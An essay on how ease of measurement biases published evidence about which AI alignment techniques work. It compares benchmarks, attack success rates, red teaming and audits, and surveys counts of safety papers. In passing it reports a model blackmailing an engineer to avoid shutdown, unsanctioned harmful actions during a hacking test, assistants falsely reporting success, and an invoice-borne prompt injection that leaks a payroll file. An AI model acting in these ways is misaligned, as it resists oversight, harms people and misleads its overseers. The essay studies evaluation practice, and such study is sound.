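# How measurability biases the evidence on which alignment techniques work

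## What counts as evidence that an alignment technique works?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers or users intend. An alignment technique is a method, usually a form of training, for changing a model to that end. Researchers who propose a technique have to show that it works. Some run the changed model on a fixed set of test questions and report a score. Others ask experts to attack the model, or to investigate it at length, and report what the experts found. Anyone can rank and average scores, but findings are much harder to compare. This difference could lead to measurability bias, where some techniques appear to work better than others only because their effects are easier to measure.

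The best-known alignment technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and developers then train the model to produce more answers like the ones rated highly. In a common variant, a second AI model rates the answers using written principles. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with more than 100 expert contributors, calls human approval a "flawed proxy" for beneficial behaviour. A proxy is what people measure when they cannot directly measure what they care about. Raters make mistakes, and a model can win their approval by flattering them. In one of the report's illustrations, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku, and the model praises the poem without mentioning that it has the wrong number of syllables.

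### Why nobody can observe the target in advance

Developers want to know how a model will behave after release, with users and tasks they have not foreseen, and especially in the rare situations where a bad action would do great damage. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that measuring this directly would require putting the model where it could cause serious harm and watching what it did. Researchers therefore study proxies, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models and signals from inside the network, and then judge how far the results apply to the behaviour they care about. Researchers who work on making models more capable have an easier task, because a benchmark usually comes close to measuring the ability they want. They can train a model, run the benchmark, adjust the training and repeat.

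*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a Cold Takes essay for a general audience, contrasts AI safety with car safety. A test crash gives a fairly good indication of what would happen in a real crash, and if a fault slips through, the manufacturer recalls the car. If a developer changes a model's training and then catches it in fewer deceptions, the model may deceive less, but it may also have become better at deception or at working out when somebody would catch it. No test can safely recreate a situation in which AI systems have a real opportunity to take power from the people overseeing them, so good behaviour under supervision doesn't show what they would do in that situation.

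These arguments do not apply equally to every property of a model. The same essay grants that testing for toxic language is relatively straightforward. Bowkis and colleagues are writing about systems far more capable than humans, where the first undetected error could be catastrophic. A company can often fix an ordinary office chatbot after a customer complains. How much the lack of direct observation matters therefore depends on the property and on how much harm a first failure would do. Making tests more realistic helps only up to a point, because realistic tests can do harm themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a government test of hacking ability in which a model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

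### Techniques and assessment practices

An assessment practice is a way of finding out how a model behaves. One example is a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a fixed scoring rule that researchers use to compare models or methods. Red teaming is a deliberate search, by people or AI systems, for ways in which a model fails. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice from military war games through cybersecurity to AI. An alignment audit is an open-ended investigation of a model for unwanted goals or behaviours that nobody has specified in advance. None of these practices changes the model unless someone acts on the findings.

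Bengio and colleagues list benchmarks, red teaming and audits among the methods for analysing risk, and treat training on human feedback separately, as a technical safeguard. Adversarial training combines assessment with an alignment technique. Developers collect attacks that fooled a model, which is assessment, and then train the model to resist them, which is an alignment technique even if the same team does both.

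This distinction changes what it means for a technique to work. Feedback training works if the model behaves better afterwards. Red teaming works if it finds real faults and the findings lead to fixes, though a red team can do excellent work on a model that its developer then releases unchanged. Ranking the two against each other makes little sense, because red teaming looks for faults while feedback training tries to correct them.

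*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that the Claude 4 models were the first that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training. The assessment found, among other faults, what the researchers call agentic misalignment. In fictional dilemmas, a model acting on its own would sometimes do things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers traced this largely to the safety training, which consisted mostly of chat conversations in which the model had no tools to use, and they changed the training for later models. The better behaviour should be credited to the new training rather than to the assessment that found the fault.

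But the researchers had to assess the models again to find out whether the new training had worked. Assessments are also used to judge techniques, so errors in an assessment lead to wrong conclusions about the technique.

### One technique, four kinds of evidence

A hypothetical company has an AI assistant that reads office email and handles files. The company trains the assistant for one round on AI feedback, aiming to stop it from helping with fraud or data theft and to make it report honestly on its own work. All the results below are invented.

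The company begins with a benchmark, giving the old and new models the same 500 requests for help with crimes. A program counts the refusals, which rise from 80% to 95%. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands for it and a metric that scores the task. Here the phenomenon is unwillingness to help criminals, the task is answering the 500 requests and the metric is the share refused. Another company can run the same test and compare results. But the score doesn't measure honesty or behavior on tasks that take many steps. The second gap is common, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of surveyed benchmarks use only isolated, single-turn interactions. The score also doesn't penalize refusing harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

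Next the company measures an attack success rate, the share of attempts that make a model produce the forbidden behaviour. Staff take 100 of the requests, disguise each one, for instance by writing it in code, and try it once. The rate falls from 40% to 15%. With one attempt per request, the calculation is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i)$$

where $P_i$ is the original request, $R_i$ is the model's response to the disguised version, and the judge $J$ (a person or a program) gives 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat this figure as an estimate of something else, the probability of success across all the attacks that matter:

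$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,s(R; P)\,]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the whole distribution of harmful requests the company worries about, and $s$ is the verdict an ideal judge would give. The 100 requests may represent $\mathcal{D}$ badly, and $J$ may disagree with $s$. The success rate also depends on the conditions of the attack, such as the number of tries. If an attack has a 5% chance of working on each try, it succeeds on about 5% of requests with one try and about 64% with twenty independent tries, when only one has to work. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such figures to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Averaging also hides severity, since a leaked payroll file and a mildly rude poem each count as one success.

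The company then hires three security specialists for a two-week red-team exercise and gives them the complete assistant, including its access to mail and files. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes such work as an attempt to go beyond tests of the model alone by imitating real attacks on whole systems. The specialists report that the assistant refuses to send the payroll file to a stranger who asks for it, but sends it when the instruction is hidden in a supplier's invoice. The company has learned of a fault that nobody had listed, and knows enough about how it arises to start on a repair. It does not know how often the trick would work in practice. To learn whether the new training made the fault better or worse, it would need the same people to attack the old model with the same effort. A different team might have found something else. Bengio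 and colleagues note that results vary with the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available to the model. If the specialists had found nothing, the company could not have told whether the model was safe or the search was weak.

Finally, outside investigators audit the assistant. With no list of faults to look for, they read its logs, question it and go through the training data. They notice that it often reports success on tasks it failed, and they trace this to the new training, in which the AI grader preferred cheerful reports. So the technique that raised the refusal score also made the assistant less honest. The company could not have learned this from its benchmark or the attack success rate, because neither involved reports on completed work. But the audit produces no figure that the company can compare with another company's audit, and its conclusion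 depends on the investigators' judgment of which oddities mattered.

The evidence also depends on what evaluators were free to see and publish. The evaluation group METR reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that the reviewers worked solely from that report and that Anthropic could veto publication. They add that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses the company's own alignment assessment as one premise in a longer argument that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

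Some of these practices produce both scores and findings. Red teams used to deliver mainly descriptions of weaknesses, but Chouldechova and colleagues observe that they increasingly deliver rates. Audits are also becoming more quantitative. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" but points to automated auditing tools that quantify deception and flattery.

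A measurement can be exact and still tell us nothing about safety. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a researcher who defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A program could count such responses without error, but the count would lack construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property that its users take it to measure. A benchmark can also return the same score every time while missing much of its target, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) raises the prior question of whether a single property lies behind a model's refusals. Judgments made without numbers need construct validity too. An auditor who calls a model "deceptive" should explain what behaviour would count as deception, which is no easier than defining it for a numerical test.

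### From single results to beliefs about what works

Few people who decide how to train or regulate AI systems read every study, so they rely on reviews. In a systematic review, reviewers search for, select and appraise studies by rules they state in advance. Bean and colleagues did this in their study of benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles from major conferences and narrowed them to 2,189 by keyword. They then applied written inclusion criteria, first with an AI model and then by hand, which left 445. Experts answered the same set of questions about each article, and a second reviewer repeated this for 46 articles to check agreement.

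A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of several studies into one estimate. This requires, from each study, an estimate of the same kind of effect and a measure of its uncertainty. The imaginary company's fall in attack success rate, from 40% to 15%, could be included if other studies used comparable attacks. The hidden instruction in the invoice can't be combined this way, so a reviewer who includes it has to describe it in words and argue for how much it should count.

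The suspicion of bias comes from this, and it involves two separate claims. The first is that alignment techniques whose effects are easy to score make up most of the published evidence. The second is that researchers, developers and policymakers are wrong about which techniques work because of that imbalance.

The literature can favour easily measured techniques without giving readers false beliefs about which techniques work. Suppose that ninety papers out of a hundred test ways of getting models to refuse typed requests. A reader who concludes that those methods increase refusals, and suspends judgment about everything else, has made no mistake. The easily scored techniques may also be better, since quick and clear feedback helps developers improve a method. Readers form false beliefs only if they infer more than the scores support, such as by taking a narrow score as a sign of good behaviour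 in general, or the absence of scores for a technique as a sign that it fails.

The first of those steps would have been misleading in a study by Kutasov and colleagues. They tried to reduce agentic misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of their test dilemmas. In one approach, they trained the model on dilemmas much like those in the test. With refined examples and about 85 million tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), the rate fell to about 1%. In another, they trained it on conversations in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. This did equally well on the test with only 3 million tokens, and the resulting model did better on a broader automated assessment that covered many other kinds of misbehaviour. Someone who saw only the test scores would have thought the two methods equally effective and preferred the second only because it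 needed less training text.

The case only partly supports the claim about belief. The researchers were not misled by the narrow score, because they already suspected that training on data similar to the test would fix the symptom and leave the underlying problem. The assessment that distinguished the two methods also produced scores. The narrow test covered too little, and a broader set of measurements was enough to show this.

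## What kinds of evidence do published safety papers use?

A count of papers should show whether easily scored results make up most of the published evidence on AI safety. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) counted papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They mainly ask whether safety research deals with racism, especially harm to Black communities. As part of that work, they compared the evidence in 2,182 papers on AI safety with that in 4,226 papers on AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

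| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of model internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits of a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

A paper could count in several rows, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Nearly every safety paper used an automated metric, which is a score that a program computes, such as the share of requests a model refuses. The percentages in the bottom rows correspond to few papers. About 24 safety papers studied people, about 17 drew on deployed systems, and about 9 audited a system.

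Red teaming is the main subject of 422 of the 2,182 safety papers, almost a fifth. But only about 135 of the 2,182 had no automated metric, so even if all 135 were about red teaming, at least 287 of the 422 still used automated scores. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) also found more automated work in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They searched preprints and scholarly databases for red-teaming work and ended up with 38 exercises in which people did the attacking and 190 works on automated approaches. So published red teaming is mostly not the kind in which specialists spend two weeks looking for whatever they can find.

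Silva and Oduro classed 398 papers as work on alignment training but did not publish a breakdown of evidence by topic. The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how these papers tested alignment techniques. At least 263 must have used automated metrics. At most about 9 (2%) can have used an audit, because no more than about 9 papers in the whole sample did.

### Who did the coding, and what counted as safety

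A language model from DeepSeek sorted 69,290 papers by title and abstract into four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and everything else. It had instructions to keep doubtful cases, and it passed on 3,172 candidates for safety. A second DeepSeek model, given longer instructions, screened the candidates' abstracts, dropped papers in which safety was only a minor topic, and labelled the methods and evidence in the remaining 2,182.

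An abstract has room for little beyond a paper's main result. If researchers measured a fall in attack success rate and also had three experts examine the model, they may well mention only the fall in the abstract. Silva and Oduro therefore treat the figures as a record of what researchers in each field choose to highlight.

To check the labels, Silva and Oduro ran a model from a different family on samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first stage. They agreed 85% of the time on whether a paper's safety or ethics concern was more than a side note, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). One author then judged the 131 labels on which the models disagreed and sided with the original label in 96 cases. None of these published checks covers the labels for methods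 and evidence. A few errors in every hundred papers would hardly change a figure of 93.8%, but they could easily double a category of nine papers or reduce it to zero.

The codebook also has labels for human evaluation and for AI models used as judges, but the published table gives no share for either. People's ratings of a model's answers may be counted under a label the table omits, so the table doesn't show that people judged something in only 1% of safety papers.

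Silva and Oduro defined safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. They chose this definition because it follows the safety policies of the leading AI companies, and they acknowledged that others define safety more broadly. When they looked up 1,882 papers that an earlier study by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had classed as safety, only 27% counted as safety under Silva and Oduro's definition. Most of the others fell under reliability or general machine learning.

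Some of the sorting rules also widen the contrast between safety and ethics. Research on how a model represents information counts as safety, but research on explanations for the people affected by a decision counts as ethics, as does most work on social bias in language models. One would expect researchers to question or observe people when studying explanations or bias, so the rules themselves move some of the evidence from people out of the safety category.

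Silva and Oduro coded evidence only for the safety and ethics papers, so their data can't be used to compare those papers with others at the same conferences. Perhaps 94% of all papers at these conferences rely on automated metrics, in which case safety researchers would just be following the habits of machine learning. We would then learn little about safety in particular from the figure, though it would still describe what a reader of the safety literature finds. That literature is young, with 1,282 of the 2,182 papers dating from 2025 and 34 from 2020.

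### Verification, deployment and values

In a pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked whether ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of their central claims. None of the papers cited any of these. Four were about training with human feedback, three about red teaming and safety evaluation, two about interpreting the inside of models and one about robustness.

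Ten papers can't show much. When a search finds no cases among $n$ papers, the upper end of the 95% interval that Navaie uses is

$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2} = \frac{3.84}{10+3.84} \approx 27.8\%$$

with $z = 1.96$. If one alignment paper in five cited independent verification, a random draw of ten would still miss all of them about 11% of the time. The interval also allows only for the luck of the draw. It makes no allowance for mistakes in coding, and Navaie did all the coding alone. Navaie argues that the result is enough to establish that the practice "cannot be common", which is fair if "common" means something like a third of papers and the ten are a representative sample. A larger study is under way, with at least 30 papers and two coders. If it also finds no cases among 30, the upper limit will fall to about 11%.

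The independent verification test is also hard for a new paper to pass, because other teams can usually replicate a result only after it is published. A later replication would not count, so the original team would have had to arrange the verification before publishing. Independent verification can also rely on easy measurement, as when a second laboratory reruns a benchmark and produces another score.

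Four of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot reported worst-case or adversarial results, namely the three on red teaming and evaluation and the one on robustness. None of the four papers on feedback training did. If that pattern holds in a larger sample, papers that propose feedback training, the best-known technique, mostly report its average performance, and tests for cases where it fails appear in other papers.

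*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a different imbalance in the titles of all 28,560 papers accepted by three large machine-learning conferences from 2023 to 2025. Of the papers that its keywords marked as alignment work, 58 to 64% dealt with training and 5 to 8% with controls that operate while a system is in use, such as permission checks, output filters and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can touch). Training work was therefore roughly 8 to 12 times as common. The paper argues for more attention to such controls, and its count is rough. Titles may not show when a method operates, and the team had to estimate part of the total because several conference web pages were only partly retrieved.

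Silva and Oduro's topics allow a crude cross-check. They include 398 papers on alignment training and 124 on safeguards, a ratio of just over three to one. The two counts use different categories, years and conferences, so a difference between their figures doesn't show that either is wrong. Training work is more common in both, but the size of the gap depends a good deal on the labels used.

Ng and colleagues counted which methods researchers study, not how they test them. The audit would support a claim of measurability bias only if training were easier to score than runtime controls. That isn't obvious, because whether a filter blocked a forbidden action is about as easy to score as anything in the field.

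Estimates of how much evidence comes from systems in real use also vary. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. They used two AI models to sort the papers on testing and evaluation, and estimated that 15 to 35% of these dealt substantively with problems that arise after release. This is far above Silva and Oduro's 0.8%, but Strauss and Moure's category included user studies and live monitoring, the estimate covered only papers on testing and evaluation, and the models left many papers unclassified.

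The evidence can narrow before anyone chooses a test. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers that aimed to align AI systems with human values, with two people coding each paper. They found that 79% of the papers didn't define or describe values, yet 90% treated values as measurable. Most (82%) used preferences as a proxy for values. Someone who wants to know whether a model respects a patient's dignity, for example, then has to rely on a record of which of two replies a rater preferred.

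These percentages need careful interpretation. The coders agreed on 89% of judgments about measurability but on only 75% of those about whether a paper defined values, with a kappa of 0.22. Smart and colleagues also built their sample from papers that cite four influential works, at least three of which are about training on human preferences or feedback, so the sample was bound to include many papers about preferences. The study does show how a countable substitute can replace the original aim in well-cited work. It did not record whether the papers tested their models with benchmarks, experts or audits.

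### What the conference proceedings leave out

General conferences on machine learning and language processing published 97.1% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's sample. The sample included only main-programme papers, not workshop papers, journal articles, preprints or industry reports. It would therefore exclude Anthropic's risk report and METR's review of it, regardless of date, as well as system cards, in which developers describe a new model and the tests it went through. One would expect to find red-team findings and audits in these excluded sources.

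Safety research also depends less on conferences than most machine learning research does. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares safety research with ethics research. For ethics, it uses the full proceedings of two specialist conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety alone, and recent safety work often came out as preprints and blog posts, so they added preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

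Many researchers post their findings on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, two discussion sites, partly because responses come quickly there. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years elsewhere. A count of conference papers leaves out any work that researchers never submit to conferences.

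Databases of scholarly work have the same gap. Strauss and colleagues began with OpenAlex, a large open index of research, which contained no Anthropic papers because it omits work that companies publish on their own websites. They collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research separately, but an OpenAI paper on feedback training with about 13,000 citations still seems to be missing. They also excluded system cards, which are the companies' main reports on how each model performed in testing.

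*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar exclusion. The team reviewed reports by the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, which test models in cooperation with the developers, but excluded them because the tests concerned subjects such as biological security rather than social impact. For outside evaluations found through their literature search, they kept only peer-reviewed papers. Both decisions make sense for their question, but a reader who combines several such studies could get the impression that institute reports barely exist, when each team had left them out.

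If 200 audit reports from those years lie outside the proceedings and none contains an automated metric, adding them to Silva and Oduro's sample would raise the share of audits from 0.4% to about 9%. The share of papers with automated metrics would fall only from 94% to 86%, and it would take about 800 such reports to bring it down to the 68.5% found in ethics papers. The missing documents could therefore change the finding that audits are nearly absent, but they probably wouldn't change the finding that automated metrics dominate.

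The 200 reports are invented, and real ones would be messier. A system card may contain an expert red-team exercise along with dozens of benchmark scores, so adding it would raise both shares. It would also count as one document, just like an eight-page paper with a single experiment. Preprints and workshop papers could use metrics just as heavily as the main conference papers.

One of Silva and Oduro's exclusions has the opposite effect. They leave out conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where automated scoring is often the main purpose of the work. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* alone reviews 210 safety benchmarks.

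Including more kinds of sources also creates problems. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* covers forum posts as well as papers. A commenter whose group appears in it reported that three of the outputs listed there seemed to have made-up titles, and suspected that a language model had written them. Conference proceedings at least provide a fixed list of real papers.

A count of papers also gives every paper the same weight, though some influence readers more than others. After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues counted only 62 papers on generative AI from Anthropic, but other researchers had cited them an average of 131 times each, compared with 22 for papers from the six universities. A handful of company reports could therefore shape opinion about alignment techniques more than hundreds of conference papers do. If those reports include audits, people may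 rely on a wider mix of evidence than the conference proceedings suggest, though the company would have decided what the reports included.

These counts don't show whether the rarer practices would have worked better. Silva and Oduro's labels record the kind of evidence in a paper without judging whether it suits the claim, and an automated metric may be the right evidence for a modest claim, such as that a new filter blocks more of a known type of attack. Only 13 of the 2,182 safety papers are mainly about auditing and outside evaluation. That could be because audits are expensive and find little, or because companies seldom give outsiders access even though audits work well.

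## How does ease of measurement decide what gets studied and published?

Automated scores dominate the published safety literature, but we can't learn why by counting papers. Researchers may prefer problems they can score, or they may work on many kinds of problems and publish mostly the results they can score. A result goes through roughly six steps before it shapes what readers believe, and being easy to measure could help it at every step.

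| Step | How ease of measurement could help |
|---|---|
| Choice of problem | Researchers soon see whether they are making progress |
| Funding | Applicants have results to show before the next deadline |
| Experiment | Cheap test cases allow larger samples and more precise estimates |
| Publication | Precise estimates of a real effect more often reach statistical significance |
| Citation | Other teams can reuse the test and compare their scores |
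| Review | Reviewers can combine the numbers in a meta-analysis |

No study seems to have followed alignment techniques through all six steps. Much of the evidence comes from other fields, especially research on human genes.

### Choosing and funding a problem

Humans have more than 19,000 genes that code for proteins, and about 5% of them account for half of the literature. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) looked for the cause in 430 physical, chemical and biological features of each gene, such as its length and its activity in different tissues. A statistical model used these features to predict how many papers each gene had, and its ranking correlated with the real one at 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. Fifteen features accounted for most of the model's predictive power, and biologists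 had already suspected that all fifteen made genes easier or harder to study with traditional methods.

A similar model predicted how much the US National Institutes of Health spent on each gene, with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 features for known links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and the disease features alone gave 0.43. Funding therefore followed a gene's practical properties more closely than its known role in disease.

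These are correlations, and a gene that is active throughout the body may be both easier to study and more important. Stoeger and colleagues found that the most studied genes were three to five times as likely to show genetic signs of importance, but received about 13 times as much attention. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* also links neglect to practical difficulty, because neglected genes tend to be active in fewer tissues and to suit standard experiments less well. An earlier analysis, *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (2011), found that biologists became much more willing to study unfamiliar proteins once research tools for them existed.

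Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, looked for a cause. The title refers to an old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because he can see there. In their model, researchers choose among projects of unknown value over two rounds. After the first round everyone learns what the chosen projects were worth, so one researcher's gamble helps all the others. Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project has a middling value $M$. A researcher who thinks only of their own return will stick with it if

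$$M - E > p_H\,(H - M)$$

where $E$ is the average value of an untried project, $H$ is the value of the best kind of project and $p_H$ is the chance that an untried project is of that kind. The left side is the expected loss in the first round from trying something new. The right side is the expected gain in the second.

In an example with invented numbers, projects are worth 0, 6 or 10, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and one is already known to be worth 6. An untried project is worth 3.8 on average, so choosing one over the known 6 loses 2.2 in the first round and gains only 0.8 in the second, on average. Each researcher therefore does best by picking the 6 twice, for a total of 12, and the group never finds a 10. Without knowing about the 6, the researchers would have spread out. If they had tried five projects between them, they would have found a 10 about 67% of the time and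 earned about 12.3 each on average.

In a laboratory version with five options, revealing a middling one cut the chance of finding the best outcome by 56% and the group's earnings by 5%. Revealing a poor option made no significant difference, and revealing an excellent one helped. The team then examined 3,864 diseases. Where biologists had found a promising but not outstanding gene before 2000, a major breakthrough afterwards was 16 percentage points less likely than where the early candidates had looked poor. To check that this was cause and effect, the team used genes shared with mice, which biologists often examined first because they are cheaper to study, regardless of how promising they were.

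A technique with a moderate benefit that is easy to measure could attract alignment researchers in the same way. But Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the effect of knowing a project's value, which is only one consequence of easy measurement. The effect was also weaker where researchers competed harder for the rewards.

The evidence on funding in alignment is mostly anecdotal. Some of it appears in the comments on Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), a forum post in which he accuses the field of working on whatever is easy. One researcher reports having pursued papers for longer than was sensible because short grants required visible progress. Another commenter wants newcomers to have one or two years of funding instead of six-month grants. A third points out that funders can hardly tell whom to support if good work shows no results for years. People who comment on such a post are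 not a representative sample, and a proper test would need records of both rejected and successful applications.

### Three imaginary techniques

Suppose that alignment techniques A and B both improve a model's behaviour by 0.4 standard deviations. A program can score the behaviour that A improves, so each study can use about 200 test cases for the old model and 200 for the new one. This gives a standard error of 0.1, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. Only experts can judge the behaviour that B improves, so a team can afford about 23 cases per model, which gives a standard error of 0.3. Ten groups study A and two study B. Journals publish only results that are significant at the 5% level, meaning the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

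The chance that a study produces a significant positive result is

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(1.96 - \frac{0.4}{\text{SE}}\right)$$

where $\text{SE}$ is the standard error and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

| | Technique A | Technique B |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Groups | 10 | 2 |
| Standard error | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Chance of a significant positive result | 97.9% | 26.5% |
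| Expected number of positive papers | 9.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of no positive paper | almost 0 | 54% |
| Smallest positive estimate that journals accept | 0.196 | 0.588 |
| Average published positive estimate | 0.41 | 0.77 |

Readers can expect about 18 times as many positive papers on A as on B, even though the techniques are equally good. The larger number of groups accounts for a factor of five, and the publication rule for a factor of 3.7. A reviewer who pools the papers on A gets an estimate close to 0.4 with a standard error of about 0.03. A reviewer of B will probably find no papers to pool.

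With a standard error of 0.3, an estimate of B's effect must exceed 0.588 to be significant, so every positive result that journals accept overstates the true effect, on average by a factor of almost two. Measurability bias can therefore make a technique look unusually powerful to readers who find a positive paper on it and untested to readers who find none.

Publishing everything would remove the exaggeration but leave B poorly understood. If the two studies of B averaged 0.4, the 95% interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.82. The teams would need nine times as many expert judgments per study to match the precision of the work on A.

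Technique C adds 0.4 to the same score as A, but only because the model has learned what the test rewards, and its behaviour after release doesn't change. If ten groups study C with a standard error of 0.1, they will also produce about 9.8 positive papers, and readers couldn't tell C from A. Larger samples or publishing the failures wouldn't help, because the studies already estimate the effect on the score correctly. To tell the two techniques apart, researchers would have to check whether the score is related to behaviour after release.

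The publication rule in this example is harsher than real ones. If half of the non-significant studies were also published, readers could expect about 1.3 papers on B. The rule also doesn't suit every kind of evidence. A red team that gets an assistant to send the payroll file to a stranger doesn't need a significance test to show that the fault exists. The example applies to claims that a technique improves behaviour on average, which is what people usually claim for alignment techniques.

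### Writing up, publishing and citing

Researchers in many fields publish mainly positive results. Psychologists can submit a study as a Registered Report, which the journal promises to publish whatever the outcome. According to figures collected in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), 44% of 71 such reports had positive results, compared with 96% of 152 standard papers. Publication bias may not explain the whole gap, since psychologists might choose Registered Reports for their more doubtful ideas.

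A similar pattern appears in at least one area of machine learning. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), McGreivy and Hakim reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve equations about the motion of fluids. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned good or bad experimental results, 220 mentioned only good ones and 12 mentioned both. In 93% of the 82 articles that compared machine learning with conventional methods, researchers claimed to have beaten the conventional method, but 79% of those claims relied on a weak version of it. Speed and accuracy are easy to measure, so ease of measurement does not protect a field from misleading results.

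Researchers with negative results also have few places to publish them. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) mentions a dedicated online journal that had seen little activity in recent years and a workshop at one large conference. One person who replied to Wentworth asks alignment researchers to write up their failures, so that others don't choose a problem based only on the successes. All this is evidence of a preference for positive results. The claim that this preference helps measurable techniques is based on the arithmetic in the example, and nobody seems to have checked it against a set of alignment studies that includes unpublished ones.

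Even when researchers publish a study, they can leave some of its findings out of the title and abstract, which are the parts most people read. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, traced where biologists drop little-known genes. In 148 studies of gene activity, the experiments picked out 18,295 genes, which were no better known than human genes in general. The titles and abstracts mentioned only 161 of them, and those were much better known. Later papers that cited the studies also kept mostly to well-known genes.

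If safety researchers write up their work as the biologists did, the abstracts Silva and Oduro coded understate how much expert judgment the papers contain. The analogy is loose, though, because among the measured quantities Richardson and colleagues compared, the number of earlier papers on a gene best predicted whether an abstract mentioned it, and a well-studied gene is not necessarily easy to measure.

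Medical researchers cite positive studies more often than negative ones. *Selective citation in scientific literature* found that positive studies on the health effects of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited. An earlier meta-analysis across several fields found a similar result. *Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke* found a far larger gap among eight trials of a clot-dissolving drug. Doctors and researchers cited the positive trials more than three times as often as the neutral ones and nearly ten times as often as the negative ones.

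Papers on neglected subjects are not always cited less. Richardson and colleagues found that, since 2001, papers on less-studied genes have tended to collect more citations than papers on popular ones. Biologists who avoid less-studied genes for fear that their papers will be ignored are probably mistaken.

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the one direct comparison for AI safety. It compares 31 papers that introduced safety benchmarks with 382 other papers on the same subjects, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). The benchmark papers did not receive significantly more citations per day, but they did receive more stars on GitHub, where programmers share code and use stars to mark projects they like.

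Benchmarks with code that ran were cited more than those with no accessible code, which fits the idea that people prefer tests they can easily reuse. But the prominence of the best-known author was also strongly related to citations, and Chu and colleagues warn that they can't separate the effects of reputation and quality. Comparing the benchmark papers with the other 382 papers also doesn't show whether scores attract more citations than expert findings, because many of those 382 probably used automated scores too. It is still unclear whether easily measured safety work gets more citations.

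### Is the field looking under the streetlight?

Wentworth explains why researchers choose easy problems with a story about two newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she has made no progress and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI models argue opposing sides before a judge. He has some small results to show, so he continues and his funders keep paying.

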